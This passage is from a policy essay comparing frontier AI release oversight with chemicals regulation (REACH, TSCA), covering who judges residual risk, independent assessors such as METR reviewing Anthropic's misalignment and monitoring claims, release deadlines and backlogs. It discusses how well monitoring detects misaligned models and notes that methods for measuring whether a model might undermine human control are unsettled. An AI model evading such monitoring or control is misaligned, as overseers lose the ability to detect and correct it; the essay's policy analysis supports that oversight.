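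It also treats identical models differently depending on which comes first. A regulator might block the first model with a dangerous ability, then have to allow an identical one if someone leaks or publishes an equivalent. One possible safeguard against government overreach in Anthropic's June framework would instead require the agency to hold all covered models of equivalent capability to the same standards.

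Most of the member policies that the Frontier Model Forum compared made some allowance for tools and models that were already available. Meta asked whether a model made "net new" outcomes possible, compared with existing tools and other frontier models. Microsoft compared its models with existing tools, including open-weight models. OpenAI could relax its safeguards if a rival released a similar model without comparable protection, but only after confirming that doing so would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also had to announce the change and keep its own safeguards stronger than the rival's. These conditions slow risk creep and make it easier to see.

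The FRONTIER Act contains a partial compromise. Its definition of catastrophic risk, like SB 53's, excludes information that the public can get in similar form from a source other than an AI foundation model. A developer can therefore defend a model's answer by showing that a textbook contains similar information, but not by showing that a rival's chatbot provides it. The exclusion covers only information, so it would not help a developer whose model can carry out cyberattacks.

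The argument about pointless bans is weaker against a duty to consult. Consultation delays a release but does not forbid it, and the regulator may learn something from a model even if rival models have the same abilities. A law could therefore use absolute risk to decide which developers must consult, and let the regulator consider rival models when it decides what to order.

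## Who judges the remaining risk

Suppose, in the invented example, a law requires consultation when a model adds more than 10 expected deaths a year. A developer that estimates a 4% chance that all its safeguards fail together is just under that threshold, but an outside reviewer who thinks 8% is more realistic would estimate about 16 deaths. No test can settle which figure is right, so the law has to specify whose estimate counts.

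The judge could be the developer, an outside assessor it hires or invites in, a committee of experts, the regulator's staff, or a security agency such as the NSA. They differ in how much they know about the model, how independent they are of the developer, and who can hold them to account for a bad judgement.

| Judge | What it knows | Independence from the developer | Who can hold it to account |
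|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Everything the company has measured | None | Regulators and courts, usually after release |
| Outside assessor | What the developer lets it see | Partial, if the developer pays it or controls its access | The developer, and readers of whatever it publishes |
| Expert committee | The developer's file and its members' own expertise | High, if members have no ties to the industry | Few people, because it only advises |
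| Regulator's staff | The file, plus whatever the law lets them demand | High, but their managers can overrule them | Courts, legislators and inspectors |
| Security agency | Its own tests and secret intelligence about attackers | High | Officials and legislators with security clearance |

### What companies put in their own files

The developer has the training records, the failed tests and the logs of what users tried, and it can rerun an experiment overnight. It also has the most to lose from a high estimate of the remaining risk. REACH registration shows how self-assessment can go wrong when the regulator first checks only whether the dossier is complete.

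Two German agencies, the Federal Institute for Risk Assessment (BfR) and the German Environment Agency, examined dossiers that companies had submitted for the first registration deadline, in 2010. *REACH Compliance* (Springer, Müller and colleagues, 2017) describes a sample of 1,814 dossiers on substances made or imported at 1,000 tonnes or more a year. The researchers looked for seven kinds of required information, including whether a substance breaks down in the environment and whether it affects reproduction. The German Environment Agency reported that 58% of the dossiers failed at least one requirement and 27% failed two or more.

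According to the BfR, the whole project covered more than 3,800 dossiers and included substances in volumes as low as 100 tonnes a year. Companies can legitimately leave out a standard test in some cases, and the project's third part also examined their reasons for doing so. The German Environment Agency's *REACH Compliance* (2020) gives the results for each type of effect. On average, 45% of the entries complied with the law, 24% did not, and the researchers could not decide on the other 31%. The consultancy CIRS reports that the failure rate ranged from 9% for reproductive toxicity to 46% for toxicity to wildlife and plants. These are percentages of entries, and one dossier can fail on several, so the 24% is not evidence that companies had improved since the earlier finding of 58%.

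ECHA found much the same in its own compliance checks, which go further than the check on arrival. REACH requires it to check at least 5% of registrations in each tonnage band. By the end of 2013 it had completed 1,130 checks on dossiers from the 2010 deadline and found 69% non-compliant, according to the trade report *Target met for 5% compliance checks of the 2010 registration dossiers*. Leena Ylä-Mononen, then the agency's director of evaluation, noted in the BfR's *Data Availability in REACH Registrations* that staff had mostly not chosen the dossiers at random. They chose some because of concern about the substance, so the 69% probably overstates how common failures were. But about 70% of the checks covered only part of the dossier and could have missed faults elsewhere. In 2018 the agency asked for more information in 211 of 286 evaluations (74%), according to Assent's *Report Finds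 Majority of REACH Registrations Missing Data*.

The BfR's president, Andreas Hensel, said that missing data increases scientific uncertainty and makes health risks harder to estimate. A gap in a dossier does not mean the chemical is dangerous. But if the company never tested the solvent for effects on pregnancy, the level thought safe may be too high, and the true risk ratio may be above 1 even though the file lists 0.5.

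ECHA responded by checking more dossiers. It had examined over 2,700 when it began preparing an action plan, and it committed to screening all registered substances by 2027, according to CIRS's *ECHA is to Improve the Compliance of Registration Dossiers*. Assent estimated that about 30% of substances would get a full compliance check. The 2027 target comes seventeen years after the first registration deadline, and companies could sell the substances in the meantime. A similar delay could outlast a frontier model, which may be obsolete within a year.

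Checking can be quick when the checker knows what to look for. The German researchers screened their first batch of dossiers by hand in five months. ECHA's *Quality observations on dossiers* (2015) puts that batch at 1,932 dossiers. The researchers had a legal list of required studies to compare each one with. No such list exists for AI, so a reviewer who finds no evidence on, say, how often a model's filters fail in languages other than English can't easily call the gap a violation. Anthropic's August 2026 risk report includes a review of the misalignment assessment by Claude, the company's own model, which is not an independent judge of whether Claude is misaligned.

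### Outside assessors

METR, the nonprofit that has disputed parts of Anthropic's risk arguments, has publicly reviewed that August report. Anthropic had claimed that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models was low as of July 2026. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) said their best guess was that this was right. But they called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and they were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version, they thought the company's monitoring was weaker than readers of that version would suppose.

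The reviewers agreed that the risk was low mainly because the models' abilities were still limited, and gave less weight to the safeguards and the alignment training. In the terms used here, they judged the inherent risk to be low and gave Anthropic little credit for reducing it. Their finding will no longer hold once a sufficiently capable model arrives, perhaps within months. A developer that wanted to skip consultation because of its good safeguards could not cite this review in support.

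METR's earlier review of a different section had a similar result. In May, METR (2026) examined Anthropic's claim that there was a very low risk of Claude Opus 4.6, or a weaker model, causing a catastrophe by automating research and development. Part of the evidence was a survey of how staff used the model. METR objected to the small sample and the wording of the questions, and found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". It wrote that it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if it had seen only the report.

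It agreed because of what happened after the release. By May, METR had evaluated the model itself, and nobody had publicly reported that the model had automated any key field of research. Anyone who must decide before release doesn't have those months of experience. With only the developer's February file, the same reviewers might well have disagreed.

If the law required an assessor to say only whether the remaining risk was high, METR would have said no in both cases, and the developer would not have had to consult anyone. The law could also require the assessor to say whether the evidence is good enough to judge the risk. The case would then go to the regulator if the assessor thought the risk was probably low but the evidence didn't show it. The EPA's "may present" finding works similarly for new chemicals.

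### How independent is an invited assessor?

Anthropic had the right to veto METR's October review or redact any part of it. Anthropic made no redactions, and METR changed none of its conclusions. However, the review was relatively lightweight, and METR worked only from the internal version of the risk report.

METR had much more access for its next assessment, on how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. But METR disclosed in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic had redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it aimed to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. That is a legitimate concern, and METR was at least able to say where it had relied on redacted material. However, METR wrote that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations,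 so outsiders have to trust the one METR chose.

In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again accepted that the risk from the July models was low. But its access led it to disagree with Anthropic about the company's early warning threshold, because METR thought it plausible that the models had already crossed it. An outsider with enough access can therefore dispute whether a developer has met the condition for extra duties, whereas under the GDPR the controller mostly decides this alone.

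In mid-October Anthropic announced a closer arrangement in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), which promised a METR team "employee-like access" and said METR would publish its results. The company was also working with SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture. Anthropic wanted evaluators who had expertise in frontier models and owned no shares in the company.

The harshest criticism of this plan, Gyges's *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (2026), came out before the details and concluded that METR is not a meaningful check. METR works from a research centre that also hosts staff from AI companies, and it acknowledges that some of its people have strong social ties to employees of those companies. It has about 35 employees, compared with Anthropic's thousands. METR refuses cash from developers but accepts valuable free use of their models for research. Gyges also traced $10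 million of METR's recent funding to a RAND Corporation programme paid for by Coefficient Giving, a grantmaker whose main funders are investors in Anthropic.

METR's record is some evidence that it judges Anthropic independently. METR has called an Anthropic report far from adequate and caught a miscounted survey answer, which an assessor simply doing Anthropic a favour would not have done. But in all these reviews METR accepted that the risk was low, so nobody has yet seen what happens when it tells Anthropic that a finished model is too dangerous to release.

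The objection that Gyges put last and considered least important is that Anthropic can end the arrangement whenever it likes. For a consultation rule it may be the most important, because the assessor's access depends on the company it may have to criticise. It is also the easiest to fix by law. A statute could give assessors a right of access and forbid the developer to dismiss one without the regulator's consent. Social ties would be harder to address by law, because most experts in the field know each other.

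Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, proposes a different protection. Cotra, who has worked on METR's investigations, wants outside investigators to publish as much of their evidence as possible along with their verdicts. Other scientists could then see whether an investigator had been careless or too friendly, and rival developers could copy safeguards that work. Trade secrets and anything that would help an attacker would have to be withheld, and Cotra accepts that some redaction is unavoidable. METR's November assessment shows how much redaction can remove.

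### Expert committees

Under REACH authorisation, expert committees assess the technical questions and the European Commission makes the decision. ECHA's Committee for Risk Assessment judges residual risk by considering how dangerous the use is and whether the applicant's safeguards are appropriate and effective. The Committee for Socio-economic Analysis considers the benefits of the use and whether suitable alternatives exist. EU member states nominate candidates for both committees, and ECHA's management board appoints the members.

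Outsiders can submit information about alternatives, and the applicant can comment on the draft opinions before the committees adopt them. The Commission then drafts a decision and submits it to a committee of national representatives. The Commission can depart from the expert opinions, and it remains responsible for the decision even if it follows them. It had both opinions when it authorised the lead chromate pigments, but a court still annulled the authorisation.

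For the invented model, the first committee would decide whether 10.7 expected deaths a year was a fair estimate, including the assumed 5% chance of joint failure. The second would weigh the 100 lives saved by drug research and consider whether access for vetted laboratories was a suitable alternative. Officials who answer to the public would decide whether to accept the deaths. This division keeps scientists from making a political decision and presenting it as a technical one, and makes it harder for politicians to adjust the estimate to suit the decision they want.

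The main objection to a committee is that the applicant writes the file it reviews. Committee members can question a weak exposure study, but they don't run their own. For an AI model, the file might describe 300 failed jailbreak attempts without mentioning a method that no tester tried. A committee could compensate by ordering tests from a laboratory it trusts. Recruiting members would also be a problem, because many of the people who understand frontier models best work for a developer, used to work for one, or hold shares in one. REACH draws on toxicologists from universities and public institutes across the EU, a much larger pool.

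### The regulator's own staff

A regulator's employees don't depend on the developer for access or income, and a law can let them demand documents. But they may still come under pressure from inside their own agency, as the EPA's new-chemicals programme suggests.

In June and August 2021, the nonprofit Public Employees for Environmental Responsibility filed complaints on behalf of four scientists from the EPA office that handled chemical risk assessments. According to a report by the agency's internal watchdog, the EPA Office of Inspector General (2024), one of the scientists alleged five retaliatory personnel actions in 2019 and 2020, after expressing differing scientific opinions, and a sixth in 2022, after filing a union grievance and after the complaints to the watchdog.

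The EPA scientists said managers had pressed them to make chemicals look safer than they were. Lerner (2024), in *EPA Scientists Said They Were Pressured to Downplay Harms From Chemicals*, reported that managers encouraged them to delete evidence of cancer, miscarriage and neurological problems from their assessments. The scientists said managers sometimes deleted it themselves. After Martin Phillips, one of the scientists, asked for an original report to be restored, the agency moved him out of the new-chemicals division, according to the ProPublica story as republished by Truthout. *Watchdog slams EPA for retaliation on chemical reviews* (Borst, 2024) reported that managers had described the scientists as "too 'conservative'" in judging risk.

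In September 2024 the EPA Office of Inspector General published five reports, one for each scientist who had complained by then. It concluded that the agency had retaliated against three of the five scientists for expressing differing scientific opinions, which violated the agency's scientific integrity policy. In one of those cases the retaliation also violated the Whistleblower Protection Act.

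These findings are narrower than the scientists' complaints because the investigations examined how the EPA treated its employees. They don't establish how many assessments understated a danger or by how much. Managers are also entitled to overrule staff they consider too cautious, since someone has to settle scientific disagreements. But the finding of retaliation suggests that at least some of these disagreements were not settled on their scientific merits.

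The EPA has an inspector general who can investigate and publish findings, and no equivalent exists for a developer's internal risk team. But the inspector general's reports came more than three years after the first complaint, and an answer that late would be of no practical use for a frontier model.

An AI regulator would probably face more of this pressure than the EPA does. The EPA reviews chemicals from many companies, and most of them matter little to the national economy. An AI regulator would deal with a handful of very large companies whose releases governments see as part of a contest with China. A law could make interference easier to see by requiring the agency to keep the reviewers' original estimate in the file. A manager who lowered the estimated chance of joint failure from 10% to 4% would have to sign the change and give reasons. Managers may instead press reviewers before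 anything is on paper, so the agency would also need to protect staff who report such pressure.

### A security agency

The NSA knows things about attackers that no developer or civilian regulator does. It can compare a model's hacking skills with what foreign intelligence services and criminals can already do, and test it against flaws that are still secret. Executive Order 14409 uses a classified threshold for cyber abilities, and the NSA's director decides which models the order covers.

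The Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, objects that the order has the director both set the standard and determine whether a model meets it, with no outside technical experts in a position to catch a mistake. If the NSA's benchmark missed a class of attack on hospital equipment, the agency would pass models that were good at that attack, and nobody outside would notice the flaw in the benchmark.

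The Federation of American Scientists proposes that federally funded research and development centres (FFRDCs) act as outside assessors. FFRDCs such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute work for the US government under long-term agreements. Those agreements restrict outside work, so the centres don't rely on money from the developers whose models they would assess. Officials with security clearance would still make the final decision. The federation compares this arrangement with FedRAMP, the US programme for approving cloud services for government use.

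Adding an assessor takes time and money. The federation replies that the cost is manageable because the centres already have government contracts, secure buildings and staff who do this kind of work. That is a fair answer on money but a weaker one on time, because the order caps the government's access at 30 days and the assessor's work would have to fit within that period.

The choice of sponsor also raises a doubt, because the Department of Defense would designate the centres under the proposal and the NSA is part of that department. A centre would be independent of the developers, but it would be checking the work of an agency within the department that sponsors it. Congress could reduce this problem by having another department choose and pay the assessor, though it would lose some of the convenience of using existing contracts.

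The NSA's expertise also covers only part of the risk. It is well suited to judge whether a model could help with cyberattacks, but someone else would need to judge whether the model could guide a beginner through making a biological weapon. Because the test is classified, a developer whose model fails may not learn enough to fix it, and the public can't tell whether the test is strict.

### Independent audits before release

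Senator Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, would divide the work differently, according to the committee's *Cantwell Outlines Comprehensive Governance Framework for Safe and Secure Frontier AI* (2026). The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US standards agency, would write measurable safety standards for dangers such as cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of human control. Developers could not release a covered model until an independent audit confirmed that it met those standards. NIST already houses the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests AI models.

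In effect, this requires an auditor's approval. It applies to every covered model, however low the developer thinks the remaining risk is, so it doesn't rely on the developer to refer itself. NIST would write the standards and the auditor would decide individual cases, which avoids the concentration of roles that the federation criticises at the NSA.

Cotra's argument is the most serious objection to any plan of this kind, although it addressed general talk of auditing, not Cantwell. An auditor needs a precise claim to check and an agreed way to check it. Cotra writes that developers' claims about loss of control are too high-level and imprecise to verify or disprove, and that researchers have no settled methods for measuring whether a model might try to undermine human control. Passing an audit could therefore give false confidence. Cotra would first have outside investigators produce much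 more evidence, then develop standards from it.

Cantwell's framework partly allows for this, since NIST would regularly update its standards as AI changes. The better reply is that auditors could start with facts that don't depend on a mature science. An auditor can check whether the filters are running on every platform where people use the model, whether the version the developer tested is the one it plans to release, and whether the monitoring logs record what the company thinks they do. Anthropic's biological filters were off on its contractor platforms for almost a year. An auditor could have discovered this with only a list of the platforms and permission to try a forbidden request on each.

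The FRONTIER Act also includes audits. The usual worry is that the company chooses and pays its auditor, as the signatories of the September accord do. An auditor who hopes for next year's contract has a reason to be lenient. The Illinois ban on auditors with a financial interest in the developer rules out shareholders but doesn't by itself remove that incentive. A regulator could assign the auditor and bill the developer. Developers might object that an assigned auditor would know less about their systems than one they chose, and in the first year or two they would probably be right.

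An assigned assessor could also help determine whether the trigger is met. The law could require the developer and the assessor to estimate the remaining risk separately, without seeing each other's figures. In the invented example, the developer might submit 8.9 expected deaths a year and the assessor 16. Since one figure is above 10, the developer would have to consult, and the regulator's staff would know from the start that the dispute was about the chance of the safeguards failing together. If both figures were well below 10, the developer could release the model without waiting. The developer and the assessor could still overlook the same problem, especially if both rely on the developer's own tests, so the assessor would need the right to run some tests of its own.

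## Deadlines and what happens when the regulator does not answer

Suppose the assessor has disagreed with the developer's estimate, and the regulator has had the file for weeks but misses its deadline to answer. The law could then let the developer release the model or make it keep waiting. American chemicals law has tried both defaults with the same agency and much the same industry, so it gives some idea of what the choice changes.

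### TSCA before 2016

For TSCA's first forty years, a company that filed a premanufacture notice could start manufacturing after 90 days unless the EPA had intervened. To stop or limit a chemical, the agency had to issue a proposed order or seek a court injunction. Otherwise it "dropped" the chemical from review, as it did with about 80% of submissions, according to EPA's *Statistics for the New Chemicals Program under TSCA*.

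The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, reviewed the results after about 25 years. According to its *Chemical Regulation* (2005), companies had submitted some 32,000 new chemicals, and the EPA's reviews had led to action on just over 3,500 of them, or 11%. In more than 1,600 cases the company withdrew its notice, sometimes after officials said they planned controls. The EPA issued orders for more than 1,200 chemicals, and for about 570 it required a fresh notice before any significant new use. The agency found that a new chemical would pose an unreasonable risk only four times, all in 1984 and all involving metalworking fluids. By June 2016 companies had filed 40,151 premanufacture notices. Fewer than one in ten resulted in a consent order or were withdrawn in the face of EPA action, based on the totals in EPA's *New Chemical Program Statistics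 Prior to June 22, 2016*.

Most new chemicals may well be harmless, so these figures don't prove that dangerous ones got through. But the EPA often had little evidence either way. It told GAO that most notices contained no test data and that only about 15% contained health or safety data. The Act did not require companies to test before filing, and some tests cost hundreds of thousands of dollars and take more than a year. The default rule also discouraged testing, because a company would probably get permission on day 91 without it and would have had to include any bad result in the notice.

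The EPA filled the gap with computer models that compare a new chemical with tested ones of similar structure. Officials believed the models erred on the side of caution, but the models' accuracy varied. In a 2001 study of polymers, the manufacturer PPG Industries found that the predictions were highly accurate for toxicity to rainbow trout but wrong in about a quarter of cases for algae growth.

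The EPA could require tests only by making a formal rule, which was slow, and the agency had only 90 days. To make the rule, it had to show that existing data were insufficient, that testing was necessary, and either that the chemical might present an unreasonable risk or that companies would make a lot of it and expose many people or much of the environment. The EPA could also restrict a new chemical until it had enough data, but this did not force the company to produce the data. Many companies gave up when the EPA asked for tests because they weren't sure that sales would cover the cost.

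The old default gave companies less freedom than it seems to, at least once reviewers had noticed a problem. When the law changed on 22 June 2016, the EPA had 334 notices under review. In 199 of those cases, the company had asked the agency to suspend the 90-day clock, according to EPA's *Day 90 Report* (2016). Some companies were negotiating the terms of an order or running tests, and others were waiting for a closer review. They presumably preferred a delay to an order based on whatever evidence the EPA had. But the threat of an order worked only when reviewers had already spotted a problem, so a chemical that looked harmless on limited data went to market on schedule.

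Permission by silence also came without conditions. A company could tell the EPA that it planned to make five tonnes a year for use in sealed equipment, then make 500 tonnes for household cleaners, unless the agency had made a separate rule about new uses. GAO found that the EPA had made such rules for only a small percentage of new chemicals. If a regulator's silence had the same effect for AI, a developer that described a release to vetted security firms could open the model to everyone a month later.

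### TSCA since 2016

The EPA must now make one of five findings before a company can start. The U.S. Code attaches a consequence to each.

| Finding | What follows |
|---|---|
| The chemical presents an unreasonable risk | The EPA must limit or ban it, by order or by rule |
| The EPA has too little information for a reasoned evaluation | The EPA must issue an order, and the company may start only as the order allows |
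| Information is lacking and the chemical may present an unreasonable risk | The same |
| The company will make large quantities, with substantial release or human exposure | The same |
| The chemical is not likely to present an unreasonable risk | The company may start at once, even if part of the 90 days remains |

The second finding is the clearest change from the old law. When a lack of information was the only problem, the EPA used to drop the chemical from review. Now it must issue an order, so a company that files a notice with little evidence bears more of the consequences.

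If the EPA misses its 90-day deadline, it must refund the company's fee and still make a decision. The company cannot start in the meantime. The EPA doesn't have to give the refund if it certifies that the company failed to provide required information or unduly delayed the review. The agency can extend the deadline by up to 90 days for good cause, but it must publish its reasons, and the company can challenge them in court.

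A refund is a mild penalty, so an agency can miss deadlines for years. GAO found that the EPA typically met the 90-day limit less than 10% of the time from 2017 to 2022. The penalty also works only if the agency has charged a fee. The EPA's authority to charge fees was due to expire in 2026, though Aidala thought in November that Congress might still renew it before the session ended (*The “Blue Tsunami” Brings Both Familiar Shores and Uncharted Waters*, 2026).

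When the EPA wants to impose conditions, it must issue an order at least 45 days before the review period ends, which means by day 45 of an ordinary 90-day review. This gives the agency a strong reason to welcome suspensions. In September 2016, every company with an undecided notice from before the change in the law had asked for one, covering 291 notices. During a suspension, the EPA can't miss the deadline and owes no refund. A regulator with a hold default can therefore appear punctual while companies wait, as long as they keep agreeing to suspensions.

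The new rule quickly changed the EPA's decisions. By September 2016, the EPA planned orders for 199 of the notices pending when the law changed. It based 12 of these orders on a lack of information and 43 only on uses that the company had not proposed but the EPA thought reasonably foreseeable. Under the old law, the agency would have dropped the chemicals in the first group, and it typically did not consider the kind of uses that led to orders for the second. More than a quarter of the planned orders therefore seem to have resulted from the change in the law, not from new discoveries about the chemicals.

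Later figures show the same pattern. Between June 2016 and April 2025 the EPA completed 2,267 reviews of full notices. It let companies start without restrictions in 34% of cases and with restrictions in 44%, and companies withdrew another 21%. It barred the chemical in only 23 cases, at least until the company produced more information, and a federal appeals court threw out nine of those orders. The EPA has since moved towards restriction. Beveridge & Diamond's *What to Expect Under TSCA in 2026* counts just 16 findings of "not likely" risk between the start of Trump's second term and 18 November 2025. All other completed reviews found that the chemical "may present" a risk.

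In his March 2026 testimony for the industry coalition, Engler compared this with making every beach owner supply shark cages because sharks and swimmers share an ocean. The Senate's environment committee published the transcript as *A Legislative Hearing to Examine a Discussion Draft* (2026). He has a point about incentives, because an official who must answer and isn't sure has little to lose by adding a restriction. Under the old law, doubt usually favoured the company.

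### The attempt to change the default again

The hearing at which Engler spoke concerned a Senate draft that would reform these reviews. Senator Alex Padilla feared that the draft would let new chemicals onto the market when an understaffed EPA couldn't finish its analysis in time. Michal Freedhoff, who ran the agency's chemicals office under President Biden, said this would resemble a return to the 1976 law. Engler's law firm, Bergeson & Campbell, read the draft differently. According to its *Senate Committee Examines Draft TSCA Legislation, Focusing on New Chemical Review* (2026), a chemical could reach the market after a missed deadline only through what the draft calls the stewardship pathway.

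If specialists can't agree on what happens under a draft law when the regulator does not answer, the draft needs to be more explicit. An AI law could specify what the developer may do on the day after the deadline.

A House draft from January 2026 would instead pressure the EPA. Hill Heat (2026) reports that the agency's head would have to personally explain each missed deadline in writing. A company could ask to suspend its review for up to 180 days, but the EPA could no longer ask for a suspension. These changes would make delays more visible but leave the hold in place. Aidala thought substantive changes to the Act were unlikely in the rest of the 2026 session.

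### How an undecided file works as permission under REACH

Under REACH registration, a company may proceed if ECHA does not respond within three weeks. The old American rule worked the same way, but with a 90-day wait. ECHA's completeness check confirms only that every required field is filled in, so a dossier with a poor rat study or an unsafe solvent can pass. The registered dossiers that the German agencies later found deficient had already passed this check, so passing is weak evidence that the data are sound or the substance is safe.

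Authorisation has a stricter test but a generous default for companies already using the substance. If a plating company uses a hazardous metal compound with an application deadline of 1 July 2026 and a sunset date of 1 January 2028, when use is supposed to end, it can apply in June 2026 and continue past the sunset date until the Commission decides. If the decision takes until 2030, the company gains two years of lawful use. A competitor that missed the application deadline, even one with a cleaner factory, has to stop on 1 January 2028.

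While its application is pending, the company in effect has a temporary licence, even though no one has judged whether it deserves a permanent one. It has no reason to hurry the Commission. The hardest cases are also likely to take longest, so the most doubtful uses may be allowed to continue for longest.

Still, the rule has a good reason behind it. The plating company's workers and customers depend on a process it has used for years, and closing the company because officials are slow would be harsh. The same reason would apply to an AI model already in wide use when a consultation law took effect. It is much weaker for a new model, because nobody has built a business on it yet.

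### Choosing a default for a frontier model

A default can go wrong in two ways. The law can hold back a model that would have done no severe harm, or let out one that does. Suppose that waiting for the regulator would cost $300 million, and that there is a 1% chance of severe harm, which holding the model would prevent. Holding is better when

chance of severe harm × cost of harm > chance of no harm × cost of delay

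With these figures, the right-hand side is 99% × $300 million, or $297 million. Dividing by 1% gives the break-even point, about $29.7 billion. The law should hold the model if the harm would cost more than that, and let the developer proceed if it would cost less.

The answer is very sensitive to the probability:

| Chance of severe harm | Holding is better if the harm exceeds |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | $299.7 billion |
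| 1% | $29.7 billion |
| 5% | $5.7 billion |
| 10% | $2.7 billion |

For harm of $1 billion, the figure in California's SB 53, holding the release makes sense only if the chance of that harm is above 23%. At $10 million a life, the attack in the invented example would cost $10 billion, which lowers the break-even chance to about 2.9%. The chance for the invented model is about 1% a year, so on this arithmetic alone, a developer that got no answer from the regulator should be free to release it.

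The arithmetic assumes that a review always catches the danger. If it would catch only half of the dangerous models, holding prevents half as much harm, and the break-even point at a 1% chance rises to $59.7 billion. Holding one model also prevents little harm if attackers can get the same help from a rival's. Waiting could itself cause harm if the held model could have found security flaws in a hospital's software before criminals obtained an equivalent.

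Delay can also do harm beyond the developer's lost sales. The invented model would save 100 lives a year through drug research, so an eight-week delay would lose about 15 lives and prevent fewer than two expected deaths from attacks. If the $300 million counted only revenue, adding those 15 lives at $10 million each would raise the break-even point to about $45 billion. Companies may also take their products elsewhere. Senator Kevin Cramer, who chaired the March hearing, said that one chemical company labels its newest products "non-TSCA" and develops them for every market except the United States. He didn't name the company and was arguing for faster reviews, but the incentive is plausible. Software releases are also easier to move to another country than factories are.

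Other factors missing from the calculation favour holding the release. The regulator can end a delay at any time, but nobody can recall published model weights or reverse an attack. The developer also bears much of the cost of delay, while other people would bear most of the harm. A developer making this calculation itself would probably count its own $300 million but leave out much of the $29.7 billion.

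A law could set different defaults for when the regulator misses its deadline, depending on whether the release can be undone. A developer planning an open-weight release would have to wait for an answer, however long it took. A developer keeping the model on its own servers could go ahead after the deadline, provided that the regulator could order the model offline within hours.

### How long the regulator should have

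Existing rules set different time limits. If an eight-week delay costs $300 million and the cost grows steadily with time, each limit implies a different break-even point at a 1% chance of harm.

| Limit | Where it comes from | Cost of delay | Holding is better if the harm exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | Longest government access under Executive Order 14409 | $161 million | $15.9 billion |
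| 45 days | Last day for an EPA order in a 90-day review | $241 million | $23.9 billion |
| Eight weeks | Basic period for GDPR advice | $300 million | $29.7 billion |
| 90 days | TSCA review of a new chemical | $482 million | $47.7 billion |

Only the last two are deadlines for an answer. The executive order doesn't require officials to conclude anything, and the 45-day point applies only when the EPA wants to impose conditions. The figures also assume that the wait ends on time. If the release is on hold by default until the regulator answers, and the answer takes a year, the delay would cost nearly $2 billion and the break-even point would be about $193 billion.

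Thirty days is enough for some kinds of checking. OpenAI settled its doubts about Astra's hacking ability in less than a month, though with its own staff and full access to the model. In thirty days, reviewers could also confirm that filters are running and repeat the developer's jailbreak tests. They could hardly recruit 200 science graduates for a new uplift study, run it and analyse the results. Ninety days might be enough for that, but that is a quarter of the commercial life of a model that its developer replaces after a year.

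A limit of about 45 days seems a reasonable compromise, with one extension for which the regulator must publish its reasons. The period should start only when the file is complete, and the test for completeness must be stricter than the one for REACH registration. Otherwise a developer could submit a file with too little information and leave the regulator to spend the first month asking for the rest.

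### Limited release while the review continues

The regulator's silence matters less if the developer can give some users access while it waits. In the invented example, the developer could give only vetted laboratories the biology features during an eight-week review. Compared with a full release, this would save about 0.8 fewer lives but avoid about 1.5 deaths. Compared with no release, it would save more than 14 lives. Limited access is therefore a better default than full release or no release, at least when most of the benefit comes from a small group of users whom the developer can identify.

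Under the US Toxic Substances Control Act (TSCA), the EPA often issues orders that let a company start making a chemical while it is still developing the information the agency wants, as long as it keeps to the order's limits. Some older orders required toxicity tests only once production reached a certain volume, which spared companies the expense for chemicals that never sold. An AI regulator could do the same, for example by letting a developer start with 10,000 vetted users and requiring new jailbreak tests before the number passed a million.

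The Act also has shorter routes for test marketing and small-scale production. A company can apply to make a chemical for test marketing, or to make no more than 10,000 kilograms a year under a low-volume exemption. The EPA's review periods for exemptions run from 30 to 60 days, and between June 2016 and April 2025 it granted 1,966 of the 2,499 applications it completed. The company still needs the EPA's agreement, because the agency must first decide that the limited use will not present an unreasonable risk. A cap on quantity also limits harm less effectively for AI than for chemicals. Ten kilograms of solvent can poison a limited number of people, but one person with access to a skilled hacking model might attack thousands of computers, so who the users are matters more than how many there are.

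If the regulator misses its deadline, a consultation law could allow release by default to a group like Executive Order 14409's trusted partners, which include banks and utilities. Public release would still wait for the regulator's answer. The developer would have some income and a strong reason to keep supplying evidence, and the public would get part of the benefit.

The law would need to define the group tightly. Otherwise, a developer could describe a million business customers as vetted because each had entered a company name and a card number. Even vetting done in good faith can fail, as it did with Anthropic's contractors. Limited release could also drag on, because the regulator may feel less need to finish its review once the most valuable users have access. A second deadline would help. When it passed, the regulator would have to approve the wider release, refuse it, or publish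 a list of the evidence it still needs.

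## Backlogs and the capacity to review

A deadline helps only if the regulator has enough people to meet it. The EPA has missed most of its deadlines for reviewing new chemicals since 2017, and its published figures show how the time is spent.

### The queue at the EPA

On 1 June 2026 the EPA had 571 new-chemicals cases pending, down from 584 in January, according to Beveridge & Diamond's *TSCA Mid-Year Update* (2026). These include full notices and applications for exemptions, such as the low-volume exemption. The total has changed little in recent years. It was 547 in November 2024, according to EPA figures, and 583 a year later.

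The American Chemistry Council, which represents US chemical manufacturers and wants faster reviews, publishes the most detailed figures on how long notices have waited. Its *The TSCA Backlog* (2026), last updated on 28 May, lists 453 chemicals under review. Of these, 416 (92%) had waited more than 90 days and 307 (68%) more than a year. Elsewhere the page gives the 90-day figure as 409 out of 446, which is also 92%.

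The EPA isn't responsible for all of this delay. A company can suspend the review period, so a year-old notice hasn't necessarily missed its legal deadline. Of the 583 cases pending on 1 November 2025, the EPA was waiting for the company in 182. It needed more information in 124 of those and a signature on an order in the other 58.

A rule from queueing theory called Little's law gives a rough average wait:

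Average wait = number of cases waiting ÷ number arriving each year

The EPA says it has recently received about 500 notices and applications a year. Dividing the 571 pending cases by that rate gives a wait of about 14 months. But the agency's table shows only 404 valid submissions in the fiscal year that ended in September 2025, which would make the wait about 17 months. Both estimates assume that cases leave about as fast as they arrive, which is nearly true here because the number pending has been stable. They also include any time the company takes to reply.

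Full notices wait much longer than exemption applications:

| Type of case | Pending, 1 November 2025 | Received in fiscal year 2025 | Implied average wait |
|---|---|---|---|
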